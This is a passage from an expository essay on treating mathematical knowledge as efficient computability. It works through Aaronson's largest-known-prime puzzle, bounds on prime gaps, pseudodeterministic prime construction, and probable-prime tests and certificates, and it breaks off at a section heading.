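# Knowing a mathematical fact as being able to compute it efficiently from other known truths

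## The question, and what "efficient" means

Mathematics has long been an awkward case for theories of knowledge. Someone who works out that 7,919 is a prime number (a whole number above 1 divisible only by 1 and itself) learns something without gaining any information from outside, because the rules of arithmetic already implied it. One proposal from computer science is that a person or a machine knows a mathematical fact when they can compute it efficiently from other truths they already have. "Efficiently" is a term from computational complexity theory, which studies how much time, memory and other resources it takes to solve problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson developed the idea in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) and connected it with an older puzzle in the logic of knowledge.

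### Two definitions that fail

Under the simplest definition, a person knows exactly those true mathematical sentences that she has stored in memory. This definition leaves out too much. Few people have ever met the sentence "83,190 is composite" (a composite number is a product of two smaller ones), but, as Aaronson points out, most would agree to it as soon as someone asked. A child who has learned to add can answer more sums than any memory could hold. A stored list could also contain "43 and 37 are both prime" but not "43 is prime", although it is hard to see how anyone could know the first without knowing the second. Hawke, Özgün and Berto (2019) press this objection in *The Fundamental Problem of Logical Omniscience* with everyday examples. For instance, anyone who knows that Jones and Smith are late knows that Jones is late.

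If we fix this by also counting everything that follows from the stored sentences as known, the definition becomes far too broad. Much of the arithmetic of whole numbers follows from Peano's axioms, a short set of assumptions that a student can learn in an afternoon. By this definition, that student knows every theorem the axioms imply, including theorems whose shortest proofs nobody could read in a lifetime. Hawke and colleagues mention Goldbach's conjecture, the claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If the axioms imply it, the student knows it, whether or not anyone has proved it. Philosophers use the term "logical omniscience" for this unrealistic property of knowing every logical consequence of what one knows.

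Omniscience is an unintended by-product of the standard mathematical model of knowledge, which the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka introduced in his book *Knowledge and Belief* (1962). An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) shows how the model works. Zoe hears a hen clucking in a yard she cannot see. The yard may also contain a dog, which never barks. Her information leaves open two possible worlds, or complete ways things could be: one with a hen and a dog, and one with a hen and no dog. In Hintikka's model, Zoe knows a sentence exactly when it is true in every world her information leaves open. So she knows that there is a hen, but not whether there is a dog.

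Suppose now that Zoe knows A, and that B follows logically from A. A is true in every open world, and B is true wherever A is true, so B is true in every open world and Zoe knows B. This holds however long the proof from A to B is. The problem is worse for mathematics, because on the usual view its truths hold in all possible worlds, so Zoe would know every one of them before she had any evidence at all. Changing from knowledge to degrees of belief does not help, because standard probability functions, as Hawke and colleagues note, give every logical truth a probability of 1.

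Hintikka saw the difficulty and warned early in the book that "he knows that q" does not follow from "he knows that p" merely because q follows from p, since the person may not see that it does. In the 1970s he and others tried to repair the model by adding impossible worlds, in which contradictions hold and which a thinker with limited powers may fail to rule out. But if the model allows any impossible world, the sentences someone knows can again form almost any collection, and the model reduces to a list of them. Another repair separates implicit knowledge, which still includes everything that follows from what the person knows, from explicit knowledge, the part the person is also aware of. This distinction is sensible, but by itself it doesn't measure how much work it would take to make implicit knowledge explicit. Hawke and colleagues instead make knowledge depend partly on what a sentence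 is about, and they deliberately set aside what an agent can compute.

Turing (1950) remarked on the missing work in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, in reply to people who held that machines can never surprise us. He thought their view came from a fallacy to which philosophers and mathematicians are especially prone, the assumption that a mind grasps all the consequences of a fact as soon as it grasps the fact. He granted that the assumption is often useful, but added that people too easily forget it is false. A programmer who knows every instruction in a program knows everything that determines its output, but may still have to run it to find out what it prints.

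### The proposal as a schema

The computational proposal puts that work into the definition. In schematic form:

> An agent knows that y is the answer to question x if it has a procedure that produces y from x and the agent's stored truths using an acceptable amount of computation.

Stored truths are the facts that the agent already has and computes from. Both failed definitions are extreme cases of the schema. If almost no computation is allowed, so that the agent may only look things up, it knows only the facts on its list. If computation is unlimited, the agent knows everything provable, since it could go through all possible proofs in order of length until it reached the right one. Aaronson illustrates how long an exhaustive search can take with the example of checking all 2^n strings of n bits. For n = 1000, the universe will have decayed into black holes and radiation long before any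 computer finishes.

Aaronson arrives at something like this schema from ordinary speech. When we ask whether someone knows Spanish or the rules of bridge, we are asking whether she has some internal method for answering a large range of questions and, he suggests, for answering them in a reasonable amount of time. He therefore treats knowing how to answer as more basic than knowing that a particular sentence is true, though he thinks complexity theory is still far from a satisfying formal account of knowledge. Because the schema is stated with "if", it can explain why people know things but not why they fail to know them. Explaining those failures is half of the schema's attraction, and its supporters need the much stronger "if and only if" to do it.

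Either way, the wording leaves four things open: which questions belong together, whose procedure it must be and what the agent must know about it, what form the answer must take, and how much computation is acceptable.

A procedure answers many questions, so whether someone can answer one question efficiently depends on which questions we choose to group it with. For example, a person who knows the trick for multiplying by 25 (divide the other number by 4, then add two zeros) can work out 25 × 36 = 900 in a second, but the trick doesn't help her with 27 × 36. She finds multiplying by 25 trivial but may not be able to multiply two-digit numbers in general in her head, and 25 × 36 belongs to both groups.

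She may also have learned the trick from a classmate whose other tricks are all wrong. Her answer is still right, but she probably does not know it unless she has some reason to trust the method. Aaronson raises the related possibility that a person has an algorithm (a step-by-step procedure) for a function without knowing that it computes that function. He also wonders where the agent's own abilities end. It is hard to say why a computer would be an unfair aid if pencil and paper are allowed.

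As for the form of the answer, the reply "43 × 37" to the question "What is 43 × 37?" is true and useless, and the natural response is to insist on decimal digits. But decimal digits are a convention. Suppose people wrote every whole number as a product of primes in the first place. Factoring would then take no work, as Aaronson observes, because the question would already contain the answer. (Addition would become the hard operation instead.)

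That leaves cost, the matter on which complexity theory bears most directly.

### Input size and polynomial time

Complexity theorists measure how the computation needed to answer a question grows with the question's length. This length, called the input size, is the number of digits, or bits (binary digits), needed to write the question down. A number's value grows exponentially with its length. A 100-digit number fits on two lines of print, but its value is at least 10^99. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* notes that a 60-digit binary numeral already represents a number greater than the estimated age of the universe in seconds.

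In school arithmetic, multiplying large numbers can take much less work than factoring them. The usual written method for multiplying two n-digit numbers takes n^2 single-digit products, one for each pair of digits, and a comparable number of additions. Finding a factor of an n-digit number x by trial division means dividing x by 2, 3, 4 and so on up to the square root of x. The search can stop there because if x is the product of two smaller numbers, one of them is no larger than the square root. The square root of an n-digit number can be almost 10^(n/2), so in the worst case, when x is prime or has only large factors, trial division takes about that many divisions.

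| Digits in each number | Single-digit products in written multiplication | Divisions in trial division, worst case | Time for the divisions at a billion a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 100,000 | 0.0001 seconds |
| 20 | 400 | 10^10 | 10 seconds |
| 100 | 10,000 | 10^50 | about 3 × 10^33 years |

Doubling the number of digits quadruples the work of multiplication but squares the number of trial divisions. A patient person could multiply two 100-digit numbers by hand in a few days, but no machine will ever do the 10^50 divisions that trial division can require for a 100-digit number. Dividing only by primes reduces that number by a factor of about 115, which still leaves more than 10^47 divisions.

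An algorithm runs in polynomial time if there are fixed numbers c and k such that it finishes within c × n^k steps on every question of input size n, including the worst case. Written multiplication of two n-digit numbers satisfies this definition with k = 2. (The input has 2n digits rather than n, but that only changes c.) Trial division doesn't satisfy it for any k, because its number of steps grows exponentially, as 10^(n/2), which eventually exceeds every fixed power of n.

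Some questions about factors can be answered efficiently. Euclid's algorithm decides whether two numbers have a common factor above 1 by repeatedly taking remainders, and it never needs more than five remainders for each digit of the smaller number. For two 100-digit numbers, that is at most 500, so we can establish that they have no common factor above 1 without knowing the factors of either. Factoring itself can also be done much faster than by trial division. Aaronson puts the fastest known method for ordinary computers at roughly 2^(n^(1/3)) steps, which still grows faster than any polynomial. Whether ordinary computers can factor in polynomial time is an open problem.

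### Why theorists settled on polynomial time

Alan Cobham and Jack Edmonds each proposed polynomial time as the criterion for practicable computation in 1965. Cobham began by asking whether multiplication is harder than addition, and he wanted an answer that did not depend on the machine used. Exact step counts do depend on it, since they change if the machine has a second memory tape or can jump straight to any memory cell. But a computation that takes polynomial time on one of these machines takes polynomial time on the others. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that a Turing machine, the simple tape-reading device that is the standard theoretical model, can imitate a computer that reaches any memory cell in one step, and that doing so at worst roughly cubes the number of steps. The cube of a polynomial is still a polynomial. Cobham also characterised the functions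 computable in polynomial time using axioms that do not refer to any machine.

Edmonds came to the idea from the practical problem of pairing off as many people in a group as possible when each is willing to work only with certain others. Checking every possibility soon becomes hopeless, since even forty people can pair off in about 3 × 10^23 ways. In *Paths, Trees, and Flowers*, Edmonds gave a polynomial-time method and used it to explain what a "good algorithm" is. The citation for a prize he won in 1985 singles out the paper as one of the first to suggest that a mathematical theory of efficient combinatorial algorithms was possible.

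Polynomial time is also convenient because an efficient program that calls another efficient program is still efficient. A definition of knowledge needs a property like this, because people routinely build one calculation on another, and it would be odd if combining two manageable steps took them outside what they know.

The Cobham–Edmonds thesis says that a function is feasible to compute if and only if some reasonable kind of machine can compute it in polynomial time. The thesis has held up well as a rule of thumb, but it has exceptions. An algorithm that takes n^1000 steps counts as feasible even though it is useless in practice, and one that takes 2^(0.000001n) steps counts as infeasible even though it would be fast on inputs of ordinary length. The thesis also leaves open which machines are reasonable. A quantum computer could factor numbers in polynomial time using Shor's algorithm.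 If quantum computers count, then what is feasible to compute, and therefore what an agent could know by computing, depends partly on physics.

For a theory of knowledge, the larger difficulty is that polynomial time describes how the number of steps grows over an infinite family of questions of one form, such as "What are the prime factors of N?" for every N. A single question has only one size and takes a fixed number of steps to answer, and any fixed number lies below some polynomial. If factoring one particular N takes 10^50 steps, one can set c at 10^50 and the bound holds. There is also a program that has the factors of N hard-wired into its text and prints them without working anything out. This program exists even if nobody knows which one it is, so the single question would be easy by the usual standard, which judges a problem's difficulty by the speed of the best program for it.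 Complexity theorists avoid this result by assigning difficulty only to infinite families of questions.

Epistemologists want verdicts about single facts, such as whether a certain person knows the factors of a certain number, but polynomial time describes how the number of steps grows over a family of questions. To use it as their standard of efficiency, they have to choose a family that includes the question and judge the question by the growth over that family. Otherwise they have to set a budget, a fixed number of steps allowed for the question at hand, as anyone asking about chess on a 64-square board must. They then have to justify choosing that number of steps over a larger or smaller one.

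## The largest known prime and the next prime after it

Aaronson has an example in which the choice of family seems to give the right answer about a single number. The largest known prime, p, is 2^136279841 − 1, which has 41,024,320 digits. Luke Durant found it in October 2024 through the Great Internet Mersenne Prime Search, a volunteer search for primes of the form 2^k − 1, called Mersenne primes. It was still first on The Prime Pages' *The Largest Known Primes* when the site updated the list on 19 July 2026. According to the University of Sydney (2024), its decimal digits begin 8816943275 and would fill 20,000 book pages, though in binary it takes up only about 16 megabytes.

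Let p′ be the first prime larger than p, which exists because there are infinitely many primes. In 2011, A. Rupinski raised the puzzle on MathOverflow of why p′ doesn't hold the record. Aaronson took it up in his essay of the same year, when the record was 2^43112609 − 1 (now seventh on the list). He first considers two conditions that seem to be all we should ask of a known prime: the expression picks out a unique number, and someone has proved that number prime. p meets both conditions, and so does p′, which is prime by definition. We can even write a program that will find p′ within a number of steps we can bound in advance. But if p′ counted as known, so would the prime after it, and so on without end, and there would be no largest known prime.

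Aaronson finds it too strict to call a prime known only if somebody can print its digits. If we had a k and a proof that 2^k − 1 is prime, he thinks few mathematicians would hesitate to call that prime known, even if the Earth had no room to store its digits.

Wikipedia editors had much the same argument in December 2023 on the page *Talk:Largest known prime number*. One wanted the article to explain what "known" means, since "the n-th prime" is also a correct way of writing down a prime. Another answered that the phrase plainly means "number that is known to be prime" and not "prime number that is known". That reading doesn't exclude p′, because p′ is known to be prime. A third editor, who has set prime records himself, answered that every method now used to prove large numbers prime works on the number's binary digits, so a computer already holds the number by the time anyone has a proof.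 He thought nobody would seriously call "the smallest billion-digit number which is only divisible by 1 and itself" a known prime. His answer describes current practice well, but it leaves open what would count as a known prime if the methods changed.

### Aaronson's criterion

Aaronson suggests basing the distinction on which algorithms we know. We have an algorithm that takes a positive integer k and outputs the decimal digits of 2^k − 1 in a number of steps that is polynomial, and in fact linear, in the number of digits. But we know of no similarly efficient algorithm that provably outputs the first prime larger than 2^k − 1.

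The criterion covers only the value of the number, and a separate condition covers the proof that it is prime. The expression 2^136279841 − 1 gives the value of p, but establishing that p is prime took a long computation. The number p′ is prime by definition, but its description as "the first prime larger than p" doesn't give its value.

"Linear" is exactly right for binary digits, since 2^k − 1 in binary is a row of k ones. Decimal digits take a little longer. A program can start from 2 and reach 2^136279841 in decimal with 27 squarings and 13 doublings. Each squaring doubles the length of the number, so the last one takes about as long as all the earlier ones together. The fastest known method of multiplying two n-bit numbers takes n log n steps up to a constant factor, a bound that *Deterministic polynomial factorisation modulo many primes* (2025) takes as its starting point. The whole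 calculation therefore also takes about n log n steps. Converting an arbitrary binary number to decimal requires splitting it in two by dividing by a large power of ten, then splitting the halves, and so on, which adds another factor of log n. For a number as long as p, log n (to base 2) is only about 25 to 27. "Linear" is therefore slightly too strong for decimal digits, but the argument needs only "polynomial".

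A more important departure from the usual definition is that Aaronson measures running time against the length of the answer instead of the length of the input. The input here is k, which has only nine digits, and 2^k − 1 has exponentially more, so printing it takes exponential time by the usual measure. Aaronson's choice is reasonable, since nobody can print 41 million digits in fewer than 41 million steps, but without it his criterion would rule out p as well as p′.

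The criterion also compares families of problems, which causes trouble for small numbers. The first prime larger than 2^3 − 1 is 11. The first prime larger than 2^31 − 1 is 2,147,483,659, which few people have memorized but any laptop can find almost instantly by testing successive numbers. Both belong to the same family as p′, for which no provably efficient algorithm is known. If knowledge depended on the family, nobody could know either prime by computing it. A defender of the criterion can answer that small cases take little computation whatever the growth rate, but then what we know depends on a limit on computation for the particular case rather than on the growth rate.

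### What it would take to find p′

Since p and p′ are both odd, p′ = p + g for some even number g. The prime number theorem implies that the average gap between primes near a large number N is about the natural logarithm of N. For p this is about 136,279,841 × ln 2, or 94 million. So g very probably has at most nine digits, and if someone told us g, we could print p′ as easily as p.

To find g, we would test p + 2, p + 4 and so on until we found a prime. Most candidates have a small factor, and a computer can discard them quickly. Removing every number with a prime factor below a trillion leaves about one in 49, or some 1.9 million candidates in a stretch of 94 million. Each remaining candidate needs a long calculation. Volný's *Počítač objevil prvočíslo se 41 miliony číslic*, a Czech news report on the discovery of p, says that a graphics processor in Dublin flagged p as very probably prime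 on 11 October 2024 and a different processor in Texas confirmed it the following day. If a test takes about a day, 1.9 million tests would take one such processor about 5,000 years. Durant's network had thousands of graphics processors, so it might do the work in a year or a few years.

That estimate is generous, because candidates for p′ can't be proved prime as quickly as p. According to Scientific American, the fast Lucas–Lehmer test works only for numbers of the form 2^k − 1, and general methods are much slower. Other quick tests can prove that a candidate is composite, which is enough to rule out the numbers between p and p′. But the first candidate to pass would only be a probable prime, and we would still lack a proof that it is prime.

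General methods prove primality in polynomial time. For a number of L bits, *Deterministic Polynomial-Time Primality Testing with a Single Binomial Congruence* (2026) gives an upper bound of about L^6 bit operations for dividing its polynomials by the schoolbook method. Faster arithmetic would reduce that figure, but the bound allows for polynomials with about L^2 coefficients of L bits each. For L = 136,279,841, a polynomial of that size would fill some 300 billion terabytes.

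So far the estimates concern an average gap. The gap after p could be much larger, and Aaronson's criterion requires a guarantee. Polymath (2010), in *Deterministic methods to find primes*, a paper from an open online collaboration of mathematicians, collects the main results about how far one may have to go. Applied to p, where n is the number of digits, they give these figures:

| Result | Longest search it allows after p | Growth with n |
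|---|---|---|
| Bertrand's postulate | a number of 41 million digits | 10^n |
| Baker, Harman and Pintz | a number of 21.5 million digits | 10^(0.525n) |
| Riemann hypothesis | a number of 20.5 million digits | about n × 10^(n/2) |
| Cramér's conjecture | about 9 × 10^15 | about 5.3 × n^2 |

Bertrand's postulate, which is a theorem despite its name, guarantees a prime between N and 2N. Baker, Harman and Pintz proved that for all large enough N there is a prime between N and N + N^0.525. The Riemann hypothesis would lower the exponent only to about one half. All three bounds leave a search that grows exponentially with the number of digits. Cramér's conjecture is that the largest gap near N is on the order of (log N)^2, which is polynomial in the number of digits.

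In an earlier blog post, *My googol rank*, Aaronson told readers that he didn't think there was a polynomial-time way to get from a prime to the next one without assuming the generalised Riemann hypothesis, and he agreed when a reader said the hypothesis gave gaps of order log² p. He corrects this in his essay, where he assumes Cramér's conjecture instead. So the proof of the Riemann hypothesis announced in November 2026, and reported in Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), wouldn't make p′ known by his criterion even if mathematicians accept it.

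It would, however, tell us more of the digits of p′. If g has at most 20.5 million digits, adding it to p leaves roughly the first 20.5 million digits of p unchanged, unless those digits end in a long run of nines, which anyone with a copy of p can check. The theorem of Baker, Harman and Pintz would give about a million fewer digits, but it covers only "large enough" numbers, so one would first have to show that p is large enough. If Cramér's conjecture is true, p′ very probably differs from p in at most its last 16 or 17 digits. We can therefore know part of p′, but Aaronson's criterion only distinguishes knowing p′ from not knowing it.

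Other recent results on primes don't make it easier to find the next prime after p. Chip's *Człowiek ustanowił rekord, a komputer przebił go w kilka dni* (2026) describes rapid progress on small gaps between primes. In 2013 Yitang Zhang proved that some gap below 70 million occurs infinitely often. By 2014 mathematicians had lowered this bound to 246, where it stayed until 2026, when the mathematician Stadlmann lowered it to 240, the company Axiom Math to 212 and OpenAI to 186. These bounds apply to infinitely many pairs of primes, but they don't limit the gap after any particular prime. Harvey's *Faster enumeration of primes* (2026) gives the first methods for listing all the primes up to N that are faster than the sieve of Eratosthenes by a power of log N. The fastest takes a little more than N steps, so for N = p the number of steps still has 41 million digits.

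### Would a proof of Cramér's conjecture make p′ known?

Aaronson accepts in a footnote that if someone proves the conjecture, expressions such as "the first prime larger than 2^k − 1" will define known primes by his criterion. By "similarly efficient" he must therefore mean any polynomial running time, since testing n^2 candidates one by one takes far more than linear time.

Suppose the conjecture were proved tomorrow. We would then know that p′ lies within about 9 × 10^15 of p, though the conjecture fixes this figure only up to a constant factor. About 180 trillion candidates would remain after removing those with small factors, and at a day per test, a million graphics processors would need about 500,000 years to test them all. The search would almost certainly end much sooner, after a couple of million tests, but we can already expect that today. The proof wouldn't reveal any digits of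 g or speed up the search, since the algorithm would still be to test one candidate after another. We would only have learned that this algorithm always finishes in polynomial time.

It is hard to believe that p′ would become known on that day. Nobody could give its last digit either the day before or the day after, whereas anyone with a computer can find the last digit of p.

Dropping the word "provably" from the criterion doesn't help. Most number theorists expect something like Cramér's conjecture to be true. If it is, testing one number after another finds the next prime in polynomial time, so without "provably" p′ would count as known now, although nobody could be sure that it did.

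Aaronson draws the line at polynomial growth because smaller differences depend too much on the machine. But for a number of 41 million digits, the difference between n log n and a higher power of n is enormous, and no foreseeable change in technology would remove it. The criterion gives the right result for both p and p′ today, but for p′ this is because of a gap in our knowledge of number theory. If that gap closed, the result for p′ would change, even though we would be no better able to answer questions about p′.

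If we instead set a limit on computing time, such as a minute or a week, p is known and p′ isn't, whatever number theorists prove about gaps between primes. If the limit is many thousands of processor-years, p′ might be computable within it, and we would then count p′ as known even though nobody has found it yet. So the limit has to be short enough that the agent could really answer when asked, and how short that is depends on who is asking and why.

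### Finding some prime beyond N

Requiring the very next prime may be too strict. Breaking the record takes only some prime larger than p, and if an efficient method produced one from a short description, that prime might count as known.

A randomized algorithm can find a prime larger than N efficiently, in the complexity theorist's sense. It tests random numbers between N and 2N for primality. About one in log N of them is prime, so the algorithm succeeds with high probability in time polynomial in the number of digits of N. But two runs will almost certainly give different primes, so "the prime that this algorithm finds" doesn't name any particular number.

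Polymath set out in 2009 to find a fast method that uses no randomness. The best such method then known, Andrew Odlyzko's, takes about N^(1/2) steps. It uses a formula based on the Riemann zeta function to estimate how many primes there are up to a given number. A more accurate estimate takes more time, and about N^(1/2) steps are enough to narrow the search to an interval of length about N^(1/2) that certainly contains a prime. The method then tests every number in the interval. For N near p, the number of steps still has more than 20 million digits. The method needs no unproved assumption, and its number of steps matches what the Riemann hypothesis gives directly.

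We could do better if we had a fast way to decide whether a given interval contains a prime. We could then cut the interval between N and 2N in half, keep a half that contains a prime, and repeat. The decision problem is in NP, the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers have quickly checkable evidence. Here the evidence is a prime in the interval, which we can check because primality tests run in polynomial time. If P = NP, meaning that every problem in NP has a polynomial-time solution, the halving procedure would be efficient. It would find the next prime after N if we kept the left half whenever it contained a prime. A proof of P = NP that came with a usable algorithm would therefore make p′ known by Aaronson's criterion without assuming Cramér's conjecture, although most complexity theorists believe that P and NP are different.

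The collaboration managed to answer a related question, whether the number of primes in an interval is odd or even. For intervals of length up to N^(1/2 + c), where c is a small positive constant, its method takes about N^(1/2 − c) steps, which is faster than Odlyzko's. For each number m in the interval, the method takes the number w of different primes that divide m, and adds up the values of 2^w. The value of 2^w is 2 if m is a prime or a power of a prime, and a multiple of 4 if two or more different primes divide m. So when the total is divided by 4, the remainder is 2 if the number of primes and prime powers is odd, and 0 if it is even. Prime powers are rare enough to count separately. From 10 to 14, for instance, the total is 4 + 2 + 4 + 2 + 4 = 16, and the remainder is 0 because the interval contains two primes, 11 and 13. The total can be computed quickly using known methods for adding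 up how many divisors numbers have.

Parity suits the halving procedure because cutting an interval with an odd number of primes in two always leaves one half with an odd number. But the participants had no fast way to find such an interval to begin with, and an interval with an even number of primes might contain none or a thousand. *The "bounded gaps between primes" Polymath project* (2014), a later retrospective on another project in the series, calls the result modest and partial and says the original aim was not achieved.

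### A randomised algorithm with one fixed answer

A pseudodeterministic algorithm uses randomness but almost always gives the same answer. This makes it a compromise between an algorithm that uses no randomness and one that gives a different prime each time. In 2011 Eran Gat and Shafi Goldwasser asked for such algorithms, and their main open problem was whether one could produce an n-bit prime in polynomial time. *Pseudodeterministic Constructions in Subexponential Time* (Oliveira and Santhanam, 2016) gave a method that was slower than polynomial but faster than exponential and worked for infinitely many lengths n.

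Chen, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Polynomial-Time Pseudodeterministic Construction of Primes*, reduced the time to polynomial. They proved that there is a randomised polynomial-time algorithm, B, and a fixed n-bit prime p_n for each n, with two properties. For every n, B outputs something other than p_n or a failure message with probability at most 2^(−n). For infinitely many n, B outputs p_n with probability at least 1 − 2^(−n), though the theorem does not identify these n.

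Their proof starts with the simple method of going through the n-bit numbers in order and outputting the first prime, which can take about 2^n steps. By a theorem of Chen and Tell, either a randomised algorithm can get the same output in polynomial time, or the simple method is so hard to speed up that its hardness can be used to build a list of longer numbers, at least one of which is prime. In the first case, B has a fixed prime of length n. In the second, going through the list in order gives a fixed prime of the greater length, in far less time than the simple method would need for numbers that long. The proof then applies the theorem to this faster method, and repeats the process for still greater lengths. Each round makes the search faster relative to the length of its output, and within a number of rounds that grows only with log n, one of them must give a polynomial-time algorithm.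 The original theorem gives an algorithm slightly slower than polynomial time, so the researchers had to improve it.

The smallest number with k + 1 bits is 2^k, so the first prime larger than 2^k − 1 is also the first prime with k + 1 bits. The plain method therefore outputs p′ for n = 136,279,842. If the first possibility in the proof held at that length, a randomised algorithm would produce p′ in polynomial time, but nobody knows whether it holds.

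Before anyone runs B, there is little reason to call "the prime that B outputs for n = 136,279,842" a known prime. B may not succeed at this length, in which case it may only report failure. The proof shows that B succeeds at infinitely many lengths, but it doesn't provide a way to find one. B's randomness is a smaller obstacle. Aaronson's criterion leaves open whether a randomised algorithm counts, but for an n in the millions, an error chance of 2^(−n) is far below the chance of a hardware fault, so anyone who trusts a computer's arithmetic has no good reason to reject B for being randomised.

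Suppose somebody runs B and it prints a number. The algorithm will have tested that number for primality, and we can read its digits, so it is a known prime in the ordinary sense. We can also be nearly certain that another run wouldn't print a different prime. However, Chen and colleagues point out that the output depends on the code of the primality test inside B. Two programs that give the same result for every number may lead B to different fixed primes, so the description has to include the text of the program.

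The theorem does show that a prime without a simple form like 2^k − 1 can still have a short description from which someone can efficiently recover its digits. At a good length, we can recover p_n from the program B, whose size is fixed, and the number n, which takes about log n bits to write. *Pseudodeterministic Algorithms and the Structure of Probabilistic Time* (2021) had earlier obtained infinitely many primes with short descriptions, though longer than these. The 52 known Mersenne primes all have short, efficient descriptions, but nobody has proved that there are infinitely many Mersenne primes.

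Later work has extended the method, but the result for primes still covers only infinitely many lengths rather than all lengths. Rai (2024), in *Pseudo-Deterministic Construction of Irreducible Polynomials over Finite Fields*, solves the corresponding problem for irreducible polynomials, which, like primes, can't be factored into smaller ones, and contrasts this with the incomplete coverage of lengths for primes. *Near-Maximum Circuit Lower Bounds for Exponential Time with Merlin-Arthur Queries* (2026) applies the argument by rounds to a different kind of object and also aims at infinitely many lengths. *Asymmetry and Complexity of Nondeterministic Computations* (2026) treats a wider class of properties than primality, again for infinitely many lengths, but uses more than polynomial time and some extra information supplied from outside.

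An algorithm that worked for every n would be a harder case for Aaronson's criterion than Cramér's conjecture is. If the criterion allows randomised algorithms, "the prime that this algorithm outputs for n = 4,000,000,000" would count as a known prime of more than a billion digits as soon as someone published the proof, even if the running time were n^6 and nobody could ever finish the calculation. The Prime Pages would presumably not list the prime until someone had run the algorithm.

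## A number that is almost certainly prime but not proved so

Anyone can write out the number made of 8,177,207 ones, but nobody has proved that it is prime. The difficulty is the opposite with p′, the next prime after the record, which we know is prime but cannot write out. Mathematicians call a row of ones a repunit and write this one as R8177207. Ryan Propper and Serge Batalov reported in May 2021 that it is a probable prime, meaning that it passes a test that all primes pass and few composites do. It was then the largest probable prime on record, about a fifth as long as p, and far too long for any general method of proof.

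### Testing without proving

The simplest test uses a theorem of Fermat. If N is prime and a is any whole number from 1 to N − 1, then a^(N−1) leaves remainder 1 on division by N. Any other remainder shows that N is composite. A computer finds the remainder by squaring repeatedly and keeping only the remainder each time, so it never has to write out the full power. This takes about as many squarings as N has bits.

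Some composites pass, such as N = 341 = 11 × 31 with a = 2. Here 2^10 = 1024 = 3 × 341 + 1, so 2^10 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 341, and so does its 34th power, 2^340. A few composites, of which 561 is the smallest, pass for every base a that has no factor in common with them.

The Miller–Rabin test detects these by checking how the power reaches 1. If N is prime, the only remainders whose square leaves remainder 1 are 1 and N − 1. For 341, we write 340 as 4 × 85 and find that 2^85 leaves remainder 32. Squaring 32 gives 1024, which leaves remainder 1. Since 32 is neither 1 nor 340, 341 is composite. In general, we write N − 1 as 2^s × d with d odd, find the remainder of a^d, and square it up to s − 1 times. N passes for the base a if the first remainder is 1 or if N − 1 appears anywhere in the sequence.

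Michael Rabin proved in 1980 that an odd composite number passes the test for at most a quarter of the possible bases. If we choose t bases independently at random, a composite passes for all of them with probability at most 4^−t. For t = 50 this is about 8 × 10^−31.

The probability that a number is composite after passing the test also depends on how common primes are, so this bound alone does not give it. Among numbers as long as R8177207, about one in 19 million is prime, and 4^12 is about 17 million. So if we picked such a number at random and it passed twelve rounds, Rabin's bound would guarantee only about even odds that it is prime. After fifty rounds, the chance that it is composite would be at most about 10^−23.

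Most composites pass the test for far fewer bases than the bound allows. Ivan Damgård, Peter Landrock and Carl Pomerance proved in 1993 that if a random odd number of k bits passes a single round, the chance that it is composite is below k^2 × 4^(2−√k). For a number of 27 million bits, the length of R8177207, that is less than 10^−3000. But nobody picked R8177207 at random, and composites of a special form can pass more often than random ones. Every repunit with a prime number of ones (above 3) passes for the base 10, whether or not it is prime. The number 2^p − 1 passes for the base 2 whenever p is an odd prime, even when it is composite, as 2^11 − 1 = 2047 = 23 × 89 is. People who search for such primes therefore use another base, often 3. The evidence that a number is prime is then partly a theorem about random choices and partly experience with how rarely composites of its form pass.

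### Certificates

Vaughan Pratt showed in 1975 that every prime has a certificate, a short piece of data that lets anyone quickly check that it is prime. His certificates use a converse of Fermat's theorem. Suppose a^(N−1) leaves remainder 1 when divided by N, but a^((N−1)/q) does not for any prime q that divides N − 1. Then the powers of a go through N − 1 different remainders before they repeat. These must be all the numbers from 1 to N − 1, and none of them shares a factor greater than 1 with N, so N is prime. The certificate lists a and the primes q, and certifies each q in the same way until it reaches 2.

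Here is a full certificate for 7,919, the prime with which the first section began:

| Prime N | Base a | Primes q dividing N − 1 | Remainders of a^((N−1)/q), in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,919 | 7 | 2, 37, 107 | 7918, 755, 5549 |
| 107 | 2 | 2, 53 | 106, 4 |
| 53 | 2 | 2, 13 | 52, 16 |
| 37 | 2 | 2, 3 | 36, 26 |
| 13 | 2 | 2, 3 | 12, 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The reader checks that each N − 1 is a product of the listed primes, that a^(N−1) leaves a remainder of 1 in every row, and that no remainder in the last column is 1. The number of rows grows no faster than the number of bits in N, so checking takes polynomial time. Finding the certificate is harder because it requires the prime factors of N − 1, which for R8177207 means factoring another number of 8,177,207 digits. Variants of the method need only some of the factors, but still far more than anyone has found.

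Elliptic-curve proofs avoid having to factor N − 1, which may be too hard. An elliptic curve modulo N is the set of solutions of an equation such as y^2 = x^3 + ax + b, where both sides need only leave the same remainder on division by N, together with a rule for adding two solutions. If N is prime, the number of solutions is close to N but varies from curve to curve, so we can try curves until this number is a product of small factors and one large probable prime q. A suitable solution on that curve then proves that N is prime, provided q is. We treat q in the same way and continue down to a number small enough to check directly, and the chain of curves is again a certificate.

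In 2023, Andreas Enge used this method to prove that a repunit of 86,453 digits is prime, a record at the time. The method's practical limit is now around a hundred thousand digits, because the work grows roughly as the fourth power of the number of digits. R8177207 has about 95 times as many digits as Enge's number, so a proof by this method would take about 80 million times as much work.

In 2002, Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena published a test, now called AKS, that decides in polynomial time whether any number is prime, without randomness or unproved assumptions. It uses the fact that, for a number a with no factor in common with N, N is prime exactly when (X + a)^N and X^N + a have the same coefficients modulo N. The full comparison has N + 1 coefficients, so AKS compares only the remainders after division by X^r − 1, with a fairly small r, and does this for enough values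 of a to make the result certain. If AKS took n^6 steps on a number of n bits, it would need about 4 × 10^44 steps for R8177207. A machine doing a billion billion steps a second would take about 10^19 years.

This result is uncomfortable for anyone who equates "efficiently" with "in polynomial time". By that standard, we already know whether R8177207 is prime, because we have its digits and a polynomial-time primality test that has been proved correct.

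### From probable to proved in October 2024

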